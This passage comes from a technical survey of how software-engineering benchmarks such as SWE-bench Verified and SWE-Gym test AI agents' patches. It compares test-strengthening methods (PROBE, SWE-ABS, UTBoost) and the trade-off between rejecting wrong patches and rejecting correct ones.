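| The link after `escape` and then `urlize` | correct | wrong |

The developers' tests for the issue make only the first check, and Trae's patch passes them. PROBE found this gap without using Trae's patch. One of its variants changed `urlize` but not `escape`, and still passed every test. GPT-5-mini then wrote a test that runs text through both functions and checks the finished link. The reference patch passes this test, but Trae's patch fails.

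This rejection is much easier to defend than the one over the numeric password. The two functions matched before the change, so Trae's patch broke something that had worked. An agent could have found the problem by searching the project for code that depends on the old format.

Such mistakes are common. Li and colleagues examined 66 of the agents' patches that the new tests had rejected. In 27 cases, the new test followed the data through several parts of the program, as it does here. In 36 cases, it used an input for which right and wrong code give different results. The other three tests checked behavior after an object had changed. One of them loads the results of a database query and then deletes them, because the patches worked only on a fresh query.

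### What a surviving variant shows

Li and colleagues found at least one surviving variant for 385 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, or 77%:

| Source of the variants | Surviving variants | Tasks with a survivor |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 209 | 50 |
| GPT-5-mini | 1,915 | 380 |
| Both | 2,124 | 385 |

The rules had up to 320 attempts per task and the model had only ten, yet the model found survivors (changes that pass the tests) for more than seven times as many tasks. The model had an advantage because it could read the tests and choose changes they would miss.

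Li and colleagues describe the 77% as tasks whose tests accept an *incorrect* variant, which goes further than the evidence. A survivor may behave just like the reference patch despite the filters, or differ from it in a way that the issue allows. They write that leftover equivalent variants would make their analysis more conservative, but such variants would raise this figure, because each one counts as a gap in the tests. PROBE produced usable tests for 211 tasks. For the other 174 tasks with a survivor, either there was no real error to expose or GPT-5-mini failed to write an acceptable test for it. The firmer figure is therefore 211 out of 500, or 42%.

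For those 211 tasks, PROBE kept 1,014 of 1,316 candidate tests. Line coverage in the patch region rose from 40.8% to 51.6%, and branch coverage rose from 41.7% to 51.2%. The generated tests contain an average of 5.18 assertions per task, compared with 2.31 in the developers' tests.

The researchers then ran the new tests on the patches of the ten best agents on the leaderboard whose patches were public. The agents' success rates fell by 4.2 to 9.0 percentage points (written as "4.2%-9.0%" in the abstract), with an average fall of 6.6 points. The two leading agents both fell from 79.2% to 75.0%, and an older version of TRAE fell from 75.2% to 66.2%. PROBE rejected 329 of about 3,850 passing patches, or 8.5%.

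Tests based on the model-written variants rejected 317 of the 329 patches, so the rules added only 12 rejections. That is at most two per agent, whereas the paper's text gives three to six. Li and colleagues got fairly stable results from three complete runs of the test generation, which produced between 973 and 1,042 tests and lowered the scores by an average of 6.2 to 7.1 points.

### Why running a line is not enough

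A test exposes a fault only if it runs the faulty line with an input that produces a wrong result, that result reaches a place where the test can observe it, and an assertion checks it. Coverage measures only whether the line runs.

The second condition fails in a scikit-learn task that Li and colleagues describe. The original tests run the relevant line, but their inputs give the same result whether the code rounds a number or cuts off its decimals, as 4.2 becomes 4 either way. An input that produced 4.7 would distinguish the two, because 4.7 rounds to 5 but becomes 4 when its decimals are cut off.

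The fourth condition fails in a Django task about `Paginator`, a class that divides a long list into pages. After the fix, a loop over a paginator should yield `Page` objects. The developers' test converts the result to a plain list and compares the contents, so three variants that yield raw lists pass. Any program that calls one of `Page`'s own methods on those lists would crash.

Li and colleagues looked for the cause of the gap in a random sample of 77 tasks with surviving variants:

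| Gap in the tests | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too few different inputs | 43 | One setting for encrypted database connections, out of several |
| Part of the patch not run | 15 | A custom method in Django, but not the default one |
| Weak assertions | 13 | The contents of a page, but not its type |
| Unrealistic surroundings | 6 | No earlier value of `PGPASSWORD` in the environment |

The last example comes from the same Django task as the numeric password example. A variant fails when `PGPASSWORD` already has a value, but the developers' test misses this because it always starts without one.

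The researchers attributed the problem to unrun code in only 15 of the 77 tasks, although some of the missing inputs would also have run new lines. Similarly, in the *SWE-ABS* ablation, tests for missed lines helped with only eight more tasks, and tests against mutants then helped with another 53. This comparison is imperfect because the initial tests may already have run most of the relevant lines, leaving little for the coverage step to add.

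Coverage still matters because tests cannot catch a fault on a line they never run. The rule with the most survivors in PROBE replaces a condition with `False`, which disables the code that depends on it. This rule accounts for 55 of the 209 rule-based survivors. Li and colleagues infer that many of these conditions are never true in any test. Even with the new tests, almost half of the lines in the patch regions do not run.

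*LoLBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests agents on long proposals for changes to large software systems, already uses both signals. Language models wrote extra tests to kill surviving mutants and to improve tasks in which the tests ran less than half of the patch. Line coverage rose from 60.1% to 78.5%, and the number of mutants killed rose from 1,031 to 1,620 of 1,688 (96%). The tests would probably catch a smaller share of new wrong patches, because the models were shown many of these mutants and wrote tests to kill them. A fairer estimate would use mutants withheld from the test writer, much as Smith and colleagues judged repair tools by tests withheld from the tools.

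## Keeping strengthened tests from rejecting correct patches

A patch passes a test suite only if it passes every test in it. Let A(T) be the set of patches that pass the suite T, and let t be a new test. Then

- A(T ∪ {t}) = A(T) ∩ A({t}) ⊆ A(T).

Adding a test can't make a failing patch pass. The new test may reject more wrong patches, but the suite keeps its old false negatives (correct patches that the issue tests already reject) and may gain new ones.

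### How a test picks up an accident

*SWE-ABS* includes a clear example from pytest, a tool for running Python tests. pytest can display the parameters of each test, and under a strict setting it crashed when a parameter consisted of raw bytes. The developers fixed this with `saferepr`, an existing function that safely turns any object into text. In simplified form:

```python
# reference patch
write(saferepr(param, maxsize=42))

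# another correct fix
write(saferepr(param))

# generated test
assert len(content) <= 42
```

The issue contains no length limit, and the function's default is 240 characters. But SWE-ABS treats whatever the reference does as correct, so the model that wrote the test made the developers' choice of 42 a requirement. A second generated test requires the output to contain `0x`, the start of a memory address, which is also just a detail of the reference's output.

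Running such a test on the reference cannot reveal the problem, because the reference always passes. The risk also grows with the number of tests. If each generated test had a 2% chance of rejecting a given correct patch, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of five tests would reject it would be 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%.

### Developers' tests have the same fault

Developers also write their tests knowing the reference patch. Zhang and colleagues measured how often this leads to false negatives in SWE-Gym, a collection of 2,438 training tasks built like SWE-bench. Two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, examined every assertion in the fail-to-pass tests of 2,001 tasks, looking for those that a patch can pass only with information that neither the issue nor the repository provides. A naming convention that an agent could infer from nearby code did not count.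 In 1,091 tasks (55%), the tests rejected an alternative fix that at least one of the models considered reasonable.

About half of these cases involve behavior that the issue does not mention. In a task from moto, a library that imitates Amazon's cloud services, the issue calls for one function to return its results page by page, but the tests also require this of a second function. In 30 of 40 attempts during training, the agent's patch failed only the test of that second function. The other causes are interfaces missing from the issue, exact strings, and arbitrary design choices, each found in about a fifth of the cases.

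In the task pandas-53409, the issue proposes to deprecate passing data in the JSON text format directly as a string to `read_json`, a function in the data library pandas. Users would instead wrap the string in a `StringIO` object. The issue does not give the text of a warning, but the test requires two exact sentences, the second of which is "To read from a literal string, wrap it in a 'StringIO' object." A patch that words the warning differently does the same job but fails the test.

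In 48 training attempts at this task, eight patches passed and 15 failed only this test. When Zhang and colleagues removed the check on the wording, 11 of the 15 passed. In one set of eight attempts, all the patches added a warning, and the two that passed reproduced the developers' sentence. That sentence can't be worked out from the issue, so the model had probably seen the pandas source code before, in which case the test partly measures memory.

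Tests like these are especially common in tasks that look hard. Zhang and colleagues gave a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, eight attempts at each task in a sample of 512 original training tasks. Of the 77 tasks the model never solved, 57 (74%) had a test that rejects correct fixes, compared with 85 of the 435 it solved at least once (20%). The models that judged the assertions did not see these results. The gap is about as wide among tasks with a single fail-to-pass test (62% and 12%), so a larger number of tests in hard tasks would not fully explain it. The gap also appears in human annotators' labels from an earlier project (61% and 21%). When a model never solves a task, the reason may therefore be an unfair test instead of the task's difficulty.

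OpenAI found the same pattern in evaluation benchmarks. In 2024, its *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* described the original unit tests as "often overly specific" and presented a screened subset as the remedy. In February 2026, its *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reported an audit of the 27.6% of that subset that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited problems (about 82 of 138) had tests that reject correct solutions, which is at least 16% of all 500 problems in the subset. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, these tests enforce implementation details or check functions the task doesn't describe, but the site wrongly applies the 59.4% to the whole benchmark.

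OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* described a similar audit of that benchmark, based on models' attempts, task data and failure records. Zhang and colleagues cite its estimate that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Frontier models' pass rate on the 731 public tasks had meanwhile risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only about 70% of the tasks are sound, models must also be passing some of the broken ones, either because the tests accept wrong patches or because the models can guess or remember requirements that the issue leaves out.

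### Loosening tests with the model that wrote them

SWE-ABS tries to remove accidental requirements in two steps. In the first, called *decoupling*, the model reviews the tests it just wrote. It is prompted to look for exact error messages, a strict order that the issue does not require, and anything else tied closely to the reference patch. The model then makes those parts of the tests more general and checks that the reference patch still passes.

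For example, a table class in the astronomy library Astropy raises an error if its first column is not the required one. The model's first test compared the whole error message with the reference's wording. After decoupling, the test checks only that the message contains "expected", "found", "first column" and the names of the two columns. This is better, but the test would still reject a correct patch with the message "'time' must come first, not 'flux'". Few agents are likely to reword the message this way, because the old one already contains all the required words. A similar test for a completely new message would reject many more correct patches.

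The second step loosens any test that rejects a mutant equivalent to the reference, which catches tests that depend on how the code is written. But SWE-ABS is designed to generate wrong mutants, so an equivalent one appears only by accident. The Matplotlib mutant that only lacked a comment could not have exposed any fault in a test, because it ran the same code as the reference.

Equivalence is also too narrow a standard, because a correct patch often behaves differently from the reference in ways the issue leaves open, as the pytest fix without the 42-character limit does. SWE-ABS prompts the models that judge each mutant to treat a changed parameter as irrelevant if the issue does not specify its value. This sensibly prevents SWE-ABS from writing a test that rejects a different limit, but it also discards the mutant that would have exposed the faulty test.

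After both steps, the researchers still had to correct the tests for 53 of the 500 tasks (10.6%) by hand, including the pytest task. *SWE-ABS* calls this figure a false-negative rate, but it is a share of tasks, not of correct patches.

The results with and without those 53 tasks raise a further doubt:

| | 53 corrected tasks | Other 447 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a rejected patch | 45 (85%) | 206 (46%) |
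| Rejected patches | 501 | 1,683 |
| Rejected patches per task | 9.5 | 3.8 |

Even after correction, the tests for the 53 tasks reject two and a half times as many patches per task as the tests for the other tasks. These tasks may allow more mistakes, or the manual corrections may have left some accidental requirements. The test with the numeric password also remained, although the issue does not justify it.

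### Rewriting the reference patch

PROBE makes new versions of the reference patch that should behave identically, and discards any test that fails on one of them. *Probe to Generate* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists 11 kinds of rewrite, including renaming variables and functions, reordering independent statements, splitting an `if` with two conditions into two nested ones, and replacing a `for` loop with a `while` loop.

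This removes tests that rely on an internal name or on the structure of the code, but it cannot remove a test that relies on accidental behavior. Let r(i) be the reference's output for the input i and r′(i) the output of a rewritten version. If the rewrite works as intended, then

- r′(i) = r(i) for every i.

A test that checks only outputs must give the same result on both versions. All 11 rewrites would keep the pytest patch's 42-character limit, so a test for that limit would pass every time.

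At least one rewrite is not perfectly safe either. It replaces `x is True` with `x`, but in Python the number 1 satisfies the second condition and not the first. A useful test that distinguishes the two could fail on the rewritten version, and PROBE would then discard the test. Losing the test weakens the suite but does not cause it to reject correct patches.

PROBE handles accidental behavior with a language model that classifies each finished test as a valid check of behavior or as specific to the reference patch. The rewrites and this screening together removed 23% of the candidate tests, and 25 of the 236 tasks with candidate tests lost all of them. Li and colleagues do not report how many tests each step removed.

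Two of PROBE's researchers also judged whether each rejection was fair in their sample of 66 rejected agent patches. The paper's results section describes all the rejected patches as invalid, while a later section mentions one ambiguous case. Either version implies far fewer unfair rejections than PatchDiff, for which most of the inspected differences were undecidable. PROBE's screening may explain part of this difference, and so may the reviewers' methods. PatchDiff's reviewers could label a case undecidable, while PROBE's reviewers assessed whether each patch was incomplete or the test too specific. Even with no unfair rejections among the 66, the true rate could still be about 4%.

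### Writing another correct fix

A more direct way to check a test is to run it on a different correct patch, which Zhang and colleagues call a *witness*. If either model flagged an assertion, each model's coding agent wrote a patch that followed the issue but differed from the reference in the flagged detail, and then ran the tests. For pandas-53409, both witnesses worded the warning differently from the reference and failed the tests.

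When a witness fails a test, this confirms that the test depends on the detail. The witnesses had few other problems. Of all witnesses, 98.3% passed every pass-to-pass test, and 92.1% also passed every fail-to-pass test that had no suspicious assertion. In 810 of the 1,091 tasks with a false negative, the witnesses from both models failed the same test.

Running the witness does not show whether it is a reasonable fix. In most cases, only the model that wrote a witness judged it. For 374 tasks, each model reviewed the other's witness and the two then debated, mostly because their ratings disagreed or they were unsure. They cleared 171 of these tasks, so one model's suspicion is not very reliable when the other does not share it.

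The two models still disagreed in some cases. In a task from the medical-imaging library MONAI, the issue describes a function that adds an unwanted dimension to a certain kind of array. The test also calls the function with the plain number 5. One model classified this call as beyond the scope of the issue because the title and description refer to arrays. The other classified it as within scope because the issue names the underlying cause and demonstrates it with a plain number, so a complete fix should handle both arrays and plain numbers.

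Two of the researchers checked a sample of assertions without knowing the audit's verdicts. Both agreed that 33 of 45 suspicious assertions tested behavior that the issue and the repository left open. Among 30 comparison assertions from tasks that the audit had kept, one researcher found three that did so and the other found one. The audit therefore misses few faulty assertions but probably reports too many. The overcount seems to affect only the easier tasks, since the researchers confirmed all eight suspicious assertions from never-solved tasks but only 25 of 37 from sometimes-solved ones. Adjusting for this would lower the 20% for sometimes-solved tasks to about 13% and leave the 74% for never-solved tasks unchanged.

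Zhang and colleagues used witnesses to check the developers' tests. Neither SWE-ABS nor PROBE writes alternative fixes to check its own tests, although a witness with no length limit would have shown that the pytest test was faulty.

### Comparing new tests with other patches

Zhang and colleagues also wrote new tests to catch wrong patches, but used a different safeguard. Every new test must pass on both the old code and the reference patch. The tests can therefore require only behavior that existed before the fix, not accidental details introduced by the reference patch, like the 42 characters. However, they cannot detect an incomplete fix.

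A new test must also pass on every other patch that passed the issue tests, unless the audit had confirmed that patch as wrong. At least one such patch must exist besides the reference. Later, the researchers ran the tests on half of the passing patches from a training run and deleted every test that rejected a patch, unless both models had labeled that patch incorrect. This left 493 tests for 143 tasks. Of the patches these tests rejected in the held-out half, both models judged 96.1% incorrect. That figure depends on the models' judgment, and in a separate sample of 15 patches that the audit had called wrong, one researcher agreed with the audit on only 10 and the other on only 12.

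The guard is so strict that it discards many useful tests. One task from the data-validation library pydantic had seven distinct passing patches, five of which were wrong. Zhang and colleagues made a test from each error, but three of the tests also rejected a patch that only one model considered incorrect, and a fourth rejected a disputed patch from training. They kept only the fifth test, which catches one of the five wrong patches. They kept no new tests for 81 other tasks with wrong patches, most often because every passing patch except the reference was wrong.

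It can also miss new tests that are too strict. All the comparison patches had passed the issue tests, so the pool contains no correct patch that those tests wrongly reject. If every patch in the pool shares some unnecessary detail of the reference patch, a new test can require that detail without anyone noticing.

### Adding the missing requirement to the issue

If a test requires something that the issue leaves out, we can also change the issue. Zhang and colleagues had a model add a short list of the requirements that the tests check, leaving out file paths, private names and the solution. In another moto task, according to the issue, removing a nonexistent permission should raise an error, but the test also requires the message "No policy is associated with the given resource." After the model added this message to the issue, Qwen3.5-9B succeeded in seven of eight attempts, up from zero.

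This guard improves the reward without weakening any test, but it works for only a minority of tasks. The audit ruled out 471 tasks as impossible to repair this way, often because a test used a private function or checked exactly how the code called a mock object. Of 588 further attempts, 184 succeeded. Most of the others failed a check, for example because the new text gave away part of the solution, and 32 still had a faulty assertion when the models audited the task again.

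On the repaired tasks where Zhang and colleagues could measure success before and after the repair, the small model succeeded 2.1 more times out of eight on average. Its success on 92 unchanged tasks stayed the same when they measured it again. These results support the audit's verdicts, but some of the gain may come from hints in the repairs. For a task from the data-versioning tool DVC, the repair had to name the function `DvcTree.open`, which also tells the agent where to make the fix. The model's successes on that task again rose from zero to seven.

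Deleting the faulty assertion would avoid such hints, but this is often hard to automate. In the sample of 512 tasks, Zhang and colleagues could not mechanically disable 104 of the 221 suspicious assertions. Adding requirements does not guarantee a fair task either. People had already written requirements for the issues in SWE-Bench Pro, and OpenAI still judged about 30% of its tasks broken.

### Scoring tests on correct and incorrect patches

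A test generator can reduce false negatives (correct patches rejected) by writing lenient tests, or false positives (incorrect patches accepted) by writing strict ones, so we need to measure both errors together. *SWEPATCHTEST* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this with 619 tasks in ten programming languages. Each task has an average of 45 correct and 89 incorrect patches by many different agents. The agent under evaluation writes tests, and the benchmark runs them on the old code, the reference patch and all the other patches.

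For task i, let g be 1 if the tests fail on the old code and pass on the reference, and 0 otherwise. Let w be the share of incorrect patches that the tests reject, and c the share of correct patches that they accept. The main score, the *joint validation rate*, is the share of tasks with

- g = 1, w = 1 and c = 1.

| Agent's model | Reference test passed (g = 1) | Incorrect patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | Joint validation rate |
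|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59.3% | 88.6% | 50.2% | 9.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.1% | 83.7% | 62.2% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.2% | 85.9% | 66.8% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.1% | 80.2% | 40.6% | 6.0% |

GPT-5.6-sol's tests rejected the most incorrect patches but also half of the correct ones. The benchmark's usual check on the old code and the reference would not have revealed these wrong rejections. The differences in joint validation rate among the first three models are not statistically significant. Claude Opus 4.8's tests were better balanced, rejecting 74.1% of the incorrect patches and accepting 76.5% of the correct ones, but its joint validation rate was only 5.5%.

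The joint validation rate is a very demanding measure. A set of tests that classified each patch correctly with 99% probability, independently of the others, would classify all 134 correctly only about 26% of the time. The two average shares are more informative for using the tests as a reward. These averages do not apply directly to SWE-ABS or PROBE, which keep only tests that the reference passes, whereas many of the tests in this benchmark fail on the reference.

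Lu and colleagues label a patch correct if it passes the official tests, so mistakes in those tests can lead to wrong labels. To limit this, they first had a language model assess the official tests, reviewed the results by hand, and excluded 270 of the 731 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. Their own example shows that some doubtful labels remain. It involves a request for the web server Caddy to support several network addresses in one setting. Unlike the official tests, GPT-5.6-sol's tests accept the addresses in any order and require an error if the setting is empty. The request specifies neither an order nor an error. The generated tests are therefore too strict about the empty setting, but accepting a different order may be reasonable.

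Lu and colleagues also used these measures to choose training examples. They trained two versions of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on recordings of another model writing tests. The first version's examples were selected only by the check on the old code and the reference, and the second's by the verdicts on all the patches, with the same amount of data for each. The second version's tests rejected more of the incorrect patches (64.4% versus 59.0%) and accepted more of the correct ones (50.3% versus 44.0%). Doubling the data then raised rejection to 72.1% but acceptance only to 51.6%, so more examples mainly made the tests stricter.

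### Rewarding a test writer for both kinds of accuracy

Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *EXECCRITIC*, put both errors into a reinforcement-learning reward. Their test agent sees the issue and the old code, and writes a test for a separate repair agent to use. During training, the system also runs the test on the reference and on up to eight other patches with known labels. It then calculates the *balanced accuracy*,

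- BA = ½ × (share of correct patches accepted + share of incorrect patches rejected).

Ordinary accuracy would favor strict tests whenever most of the patches are wrong. With one correct and seven incorrect patches, a test that rejects all eight gives the right verdict on seven of them, but its balanced accuracy is only 50%. The reward has five levels:

| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| No valid test | −0.2 |
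| The test passes on the old code or fails on the reference | 0 |
| Both are right, BA below 80% | 0.2 |
| Both are right, BA from 80% to just under 100% | 0.5 |
| Both are right, BA of 100% | 1 |

Suppose there are four correct and four incorrect patches. A test that rejects every incorrect patch and one correct patch has a balanced accuracy of 87.5% and gets a reward of 0.5. If it rejects two correct patches, its balanced accuracy is 75% and its reward is 0.2. Very long attempts get half the reward.

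The agent began as Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, whose tests failed on the old code and passed on the reference patch in 22.2% of tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Training it to imitate a stronger model raised this to 39.6%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 62.2%. GPT-5.6-sol reached 87.8%. This measure uses only one correct patch per task, so it does not show how much the training reduced wrongful rejections of other correct patches.

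Tao and colleagues also measured how bad tests affect code repair. Their repair agent solved 61.2% of tasks when it submitted its first patch without any generated tests. It solved only 57.3% when it could revise its patch in response to tests written by the untrained model, because bad tests can lead it to change a correct patch. With the trained agent's tests, it solved 64.1%.

The labels for the eight patches again come from the official tests. If those tests reject a correct patch because it lacks a private helper, the test agent is rewarded for rejecting that patch too. Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to correct and incorrect patches, but it cannot fix a wrong label. The training tasks would therefore first need an audit like the one Zhang and colleagues did on SWE-Gym.

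## Incorrect patches that strengthened tests still accept

Safeguards against rejecting correct patches discard or loosen tests, some of which would have caught wrong patches. Counting the wrong patches that still pass requires judging them by something other than the tests. The SWE-Gym audit did this most directly.

### Counting wrong patches that pass

Zhang and colleagues started with 512 tasks that had passed their check for unfair tests. The small model Qwen3.5-9B attempted each task eight times and produced 1,854 distinct passing patches. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol then labeled every patch correct, incorrect or uncertain. Their prompts included the issue and the relevant code, but not the reference patch or the tests. A model that labeled a patch incorrect also wrote *counterexamples*, scripts meant to expose the mistake.

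Let o(i), r(i) and c(i) be the outputs of script i on the old code, the reference patch and the candidate. A patch counted as a false positive only if both models labeled it incorrect and a script showed that

- o(i) = r(i) and c(i) ≠ r(i).

Such a script reveals a regression, because the candidate patch changed something the developers' fix did not change. For example, one patch for the task pandas-50796 passes every original test but ignores `into=`, a setting that lets the caller choose what kind of dictionary pandas returns.

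This rule identified 484 false positives, or 26.1% of the passing patches. Only 36.6% were labeled correct by both models. The remaining 37.3% met neither condition and were left undetermined.

The rule misses incomplete fixes because, on an input that such a fix doesn't handle, the candidate usually still behaves like the old code. Then c(i) = o(i), and no script using that input can meet the condition. For example, the wrong candidate for the toy function `shorten` returns `"cat..."` for `shorten("cat", 3)`, as does the old code, so the audit would not have counted it as a false positive. The undetermined group also contains 172 patches that both models labeled incorrect without producing a working counterexample.

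In the human check, one researcher confirmed only 10 of 15 false positives and the other only 12, which suggests some errors in the other direction. If those rates held for all 484, confirmed regressions would make up 17% to 21% of the passing patches. Each researcher also rejected one of 15 patches that both models had labeled correct. These samples are small, but around a fifth seems a reasonable estimate for the share of regressions, before counting any incomplete fixes.

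False positives appeared in 224 of the 432 tasks with a passing patch, and they made up 19% to 36% of the passing patches at each level of difficulty.

### Turning counterexamples into tests

Zhang and colleagues turned the counterexamples into 493 new tests for 143 tasks. In pandas-50796, five of the six distinct passing patches were false positives. Their guard against overly strict tests required a second acceptable patch, and the sixth could serve as that patch. The new tests reject all five wrong patches in this task, compared with one of five in the pydantic task.

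Overall, the new tests reject 264 of the 484 false positives they came from (55%). They did worse on patches that the model wrote later, in training runs that used the original tests. A sample of 300 passing patches from those runs contained 87 false positives:

| Result under the new tests | False positives |
|---|---|
| Rejected | 22 |
| Accepted, although the task had new tests | 20 |
| Accepted, because the task had no new tests | 45 |

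The tests caught only a quarter of the 87 regressions, but about half of those on tasks that had any tests. Most of the misses happened because the guard had discarded every test for a task, or because the first round had produced no counterexample to build one from. Finding a second trustworthy patch for more tasks might therefore help more than writing better tests for the 143. The 87 include no incomplete fixes, so the result doesn't show how well the tests catch those.

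### A check that the original tests already passed

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic-SWE*, strengthened far more tasks but required less of the new tests. They first had a language model, Qwen3.8-27B, write plausible but wrong patches for each of 17,861 training tasks from three collections, using the issue alone, and run them through the scoring program. In 5,351 tasks (30%), such a patch earned the full reward. One of these tasks comes from the image library Pillow, where inverting a black-and-white image raised an error. The only test that decides the reward calls the inversion function and ignores the result, so a patch that returns the image unchanged passes.

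The same model then wrote stricter tests, and the researchers accepted them for 4,909 of the 5,351 tasks. The final check required the reference patch to pass and the old code to fail. But the original tests had already met that condition, so meeting it does not show that the new tests reject any wrong patch. A later version of the procedure requires them to do so, but Liu and colleagues have run it on only 20 tasks. In 114 of the accepted tasks, the added test was never used in grading.

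Other work rates each task as a whole. According to Zhang and colleagues, *The Verification Horizon* (June 2026) uses an agent to do this. Such ratings can help remove tasks with poor tests, but they don't identify which passing patches are wrong.

### Comparing UTBoost, PROBE and SWE-ABS

Researchers have tried UTBoost, PROBE and SWE-ABS on SWE-bench Verified, with very different yields. Li and colleagues also reran UTBoost with PROBE's model, GPT-5-mini, on the same patches they used for PROBE.

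| Method | Passing patches | Tasks strengthened | Patches rejected | Average fall in score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTBoost, as assessed in *SWE-ABS* | 11,041 | 10 | 105 (1%) | 0.7 |
| UTBoost, rerun by Li and colleagues | about 3,850 | not given | 129 (3%) | 2.4 |
| PROBE | about 3,850 | 211 | 329 (9%) | 6.6 |
| SWE-ABS | 11,041 | 251 | 2,184 (20%) | 14.6 |

The task counts are defined differently. *SWE-ABS* counts only tasks on which an agent's patch now fails, and PROBE's 211 may include other tasks. The patches differ too, and Wu and colleagues advise against comparing detection rates from different sets of patches.

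Seven leaderboard entries appear in both studies with the same original scores, which allows a fairer comparison. Their average score falls from 76.6% to 69.3% with PROBE's tests and to 61.8% with SWE-ABS's. PROBE's tests reject 256 patches and SWE-ABS's reject 517, so at least 261 patches pass PROBE's tests but fail SWE-ABS's. Each is either an incorrect patch that PROBE's tests accept or a correct one that SWE-ABS's tests reject.

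Evidence supports both explanations. PROBE has no new tests for 289 of the 500 tasks, so it cannot reject anything there. SWE-ABS's tests, however, needed manual correction in 53 tasks, and the unjustified test with the numeric password still rejects 25 patches. SWE-ABS's reviewers sorted 100 rejected patches by type of error, with no category for a correct patch. PROBE's reviewers checked whether each rejection was fair and found at most one doubtful case in 66. PROBE's 9% is therefore better supported as a minimum, and the true share is probably higher. SWE-ABS's 20% is not a maximum, since its tests can also miss errors. A review of a random sample of those 261 patches would show which explanation matters more.

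The second run of UTBoost raises a similar question, because it and PROBE rejected only 14 of the same patches. Suppose that all the rejections were justified and that the two methods found wrong patches independently. PROBE would then catch the same share of all wrong patches as it caught of UTBoost's, which is 14 of 129, or 11%. The total number of wrong patches would be

- 329 × 129 / 14 ≈ 3,030,

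or 79% of all the passing patches. This is hardly believable, so at least one assumption is false. Li and colleagues conclude that the methods detect different kinds of mistakes, which would mean that each misses most of what the other finds. But UTBoost may also have rejected correct patches. The original study relied on two experts to review every discrepancy, whereas Li and colleagues describe only an automatic run and checked only PROBE's rejections by hand.

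A low yield is just as hard to interpret within one method. SWE-ABS strengthened the tests for 18 of the 22 Astropy tasks but only 9 of the 32 scikit-learn tasks. On SWE-Bench Pro, it strengthened the tests for 49 of 65 Python tasks and 2 of 11 TypeScript tasks. The yield on scikit-learn may be low because its developers write better tests, or because GPT-5 is worse at writing tests for numerical code.

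### Inputs that no test tries

Some faults appear only when two unusual conditions occur together. *SWE-ABS* describes one in Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. When Pylint starts, it must remove the current folder from the list of places where Python looks for modules. A patch by the agent Warp miscalculates the folder's position in that list if the list begins with a custom entry and the environment variable `PYTHONPATH` also ends with a colon. The original tests checked only removals from the first position.

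SWE-ABS found this combination, but a test writer who varies one thing at a time is unlikely to. If each condition occurs in one test out of ten, independently of the other, only one test in a hundred has both. A suite of 20 such tests would miss the fault 82% of the time. UTBoost's test for seaborn likewise catches the crash but not the wrong curve that the same patch draws when both columns have gaps. Mutants and coverage reports direct the test writer to particular code, but someone still has to think of an input that exposes the fault.

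### Effects far from the changed function

PROBE caught the agent patch that omitted the change to Django's `urlize` because the developers had changed that function, so one of the variants could alter it. If a candidate breaks a function that the developers never touched, no variant would prompt a test for it, so such a test could arise only by chance.

Agents often make changes that the reference patch lacks, as in 21 of the 77 patches in the inspected PatchDiff sample. SWE-ABS has a similar limit because its coverage step considers only the changed function or class. The paper's example is a utility function that several modules call under different assumptions. Tracing effects through the whole project would find more of the relevant code, but the researchers expect this to be too resource-intensive for large benchmarks.

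PatchDiff works better here because it looks for tests that reach a function changed by either patch. The developers' full test suite also helps, since it covers code far from the issue. Neither is enough if no existing test reaches the affected code, because PatchDiff also starts from the project's own tests.

### Faults in the reference patch

A comparison cannot reveal a mistake that the reference patch also makes. If S(i) is the set of acceptable results for the input i, the undetectable case is

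- c(i) = r(i) and r(i) ∉ S(i).

Liu and colleagues' audit rejected 926 of the 17,861 tasks, or 5.2%, because the model judged that the reference patch didn't really fix the issue. In 814 of them, the developers had fixed only part of the problem. The share was 9.4% in SWE-rebench V2, 3.7% in Scale-SWE and 2.7% in R2E-Gym. These are one model's judgments, and some developers may have deliberately left part of an issue for later, though an agent that sees only the issue can't know that.

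If the reference patch is only a partial fix, a candidate that repairs the same part passes every test that the reference passes. A candidate that repairs everything may fail if a new test requires the behavior that the developers left broken. In 307 of the 926 tasks, the original tests were also too loose. Liu and colleagues did not strengthen those tests because they had no good patch to check the new ones against.

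One task in SWE-Bench Pro requires a wrong result. It comes from Flipt, a program for switching software features on and off, in which the operator "is not one of" originally did the same thing as "is one of". One test checks whether 3 is not one of the numbers 5, 3.14159 and 4, and passes only if the code returns false. The developers later corrected the operator, but the task uses the earlier tests.

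| Operator | Correct answer for 3 | Reference patch | Original test |
|---|---|---|---|
| "is one of" 5, 3.14159, 4 | false | false | expects false |
| "is not one of" 5, 3.14159, 4 | true | false | expects false |

Strengthening the tests would not expose this error. If a model wrote a correct test for the operator, the reference patch would fail it. SWE-ABS would then change the expected output until the reference passed, and PROBE would discard the test. UTBoost would detect no difference between the patches, because every candidate that passes the original tests has the same error.

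### Mistakes that patch writers and test writers share

When a model writes both the patch and the test, it may misread the issue the same way both times. Wu and colleagues point out that a new test can cover more behavior and still be based on the misinterpretation that led to the wrong patch.

Liu and colleagues report a case in which one model had the same idea in two separate sessions. The program doccmd runs commands on the code examples in documentation, and an issue requests that it also search folders. In one session, Qwen3.8-27B wrote an incorrect patch that looks only for the two file extensions in the issue's example and ignores the user's settings. In the other, without seeing that patch, the model came up with the same shortcut and wrote tests that reject it. The repetition helped here, but if the same ideas keep recurring, a mistake that the model misses once may also be missed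 in every later session.

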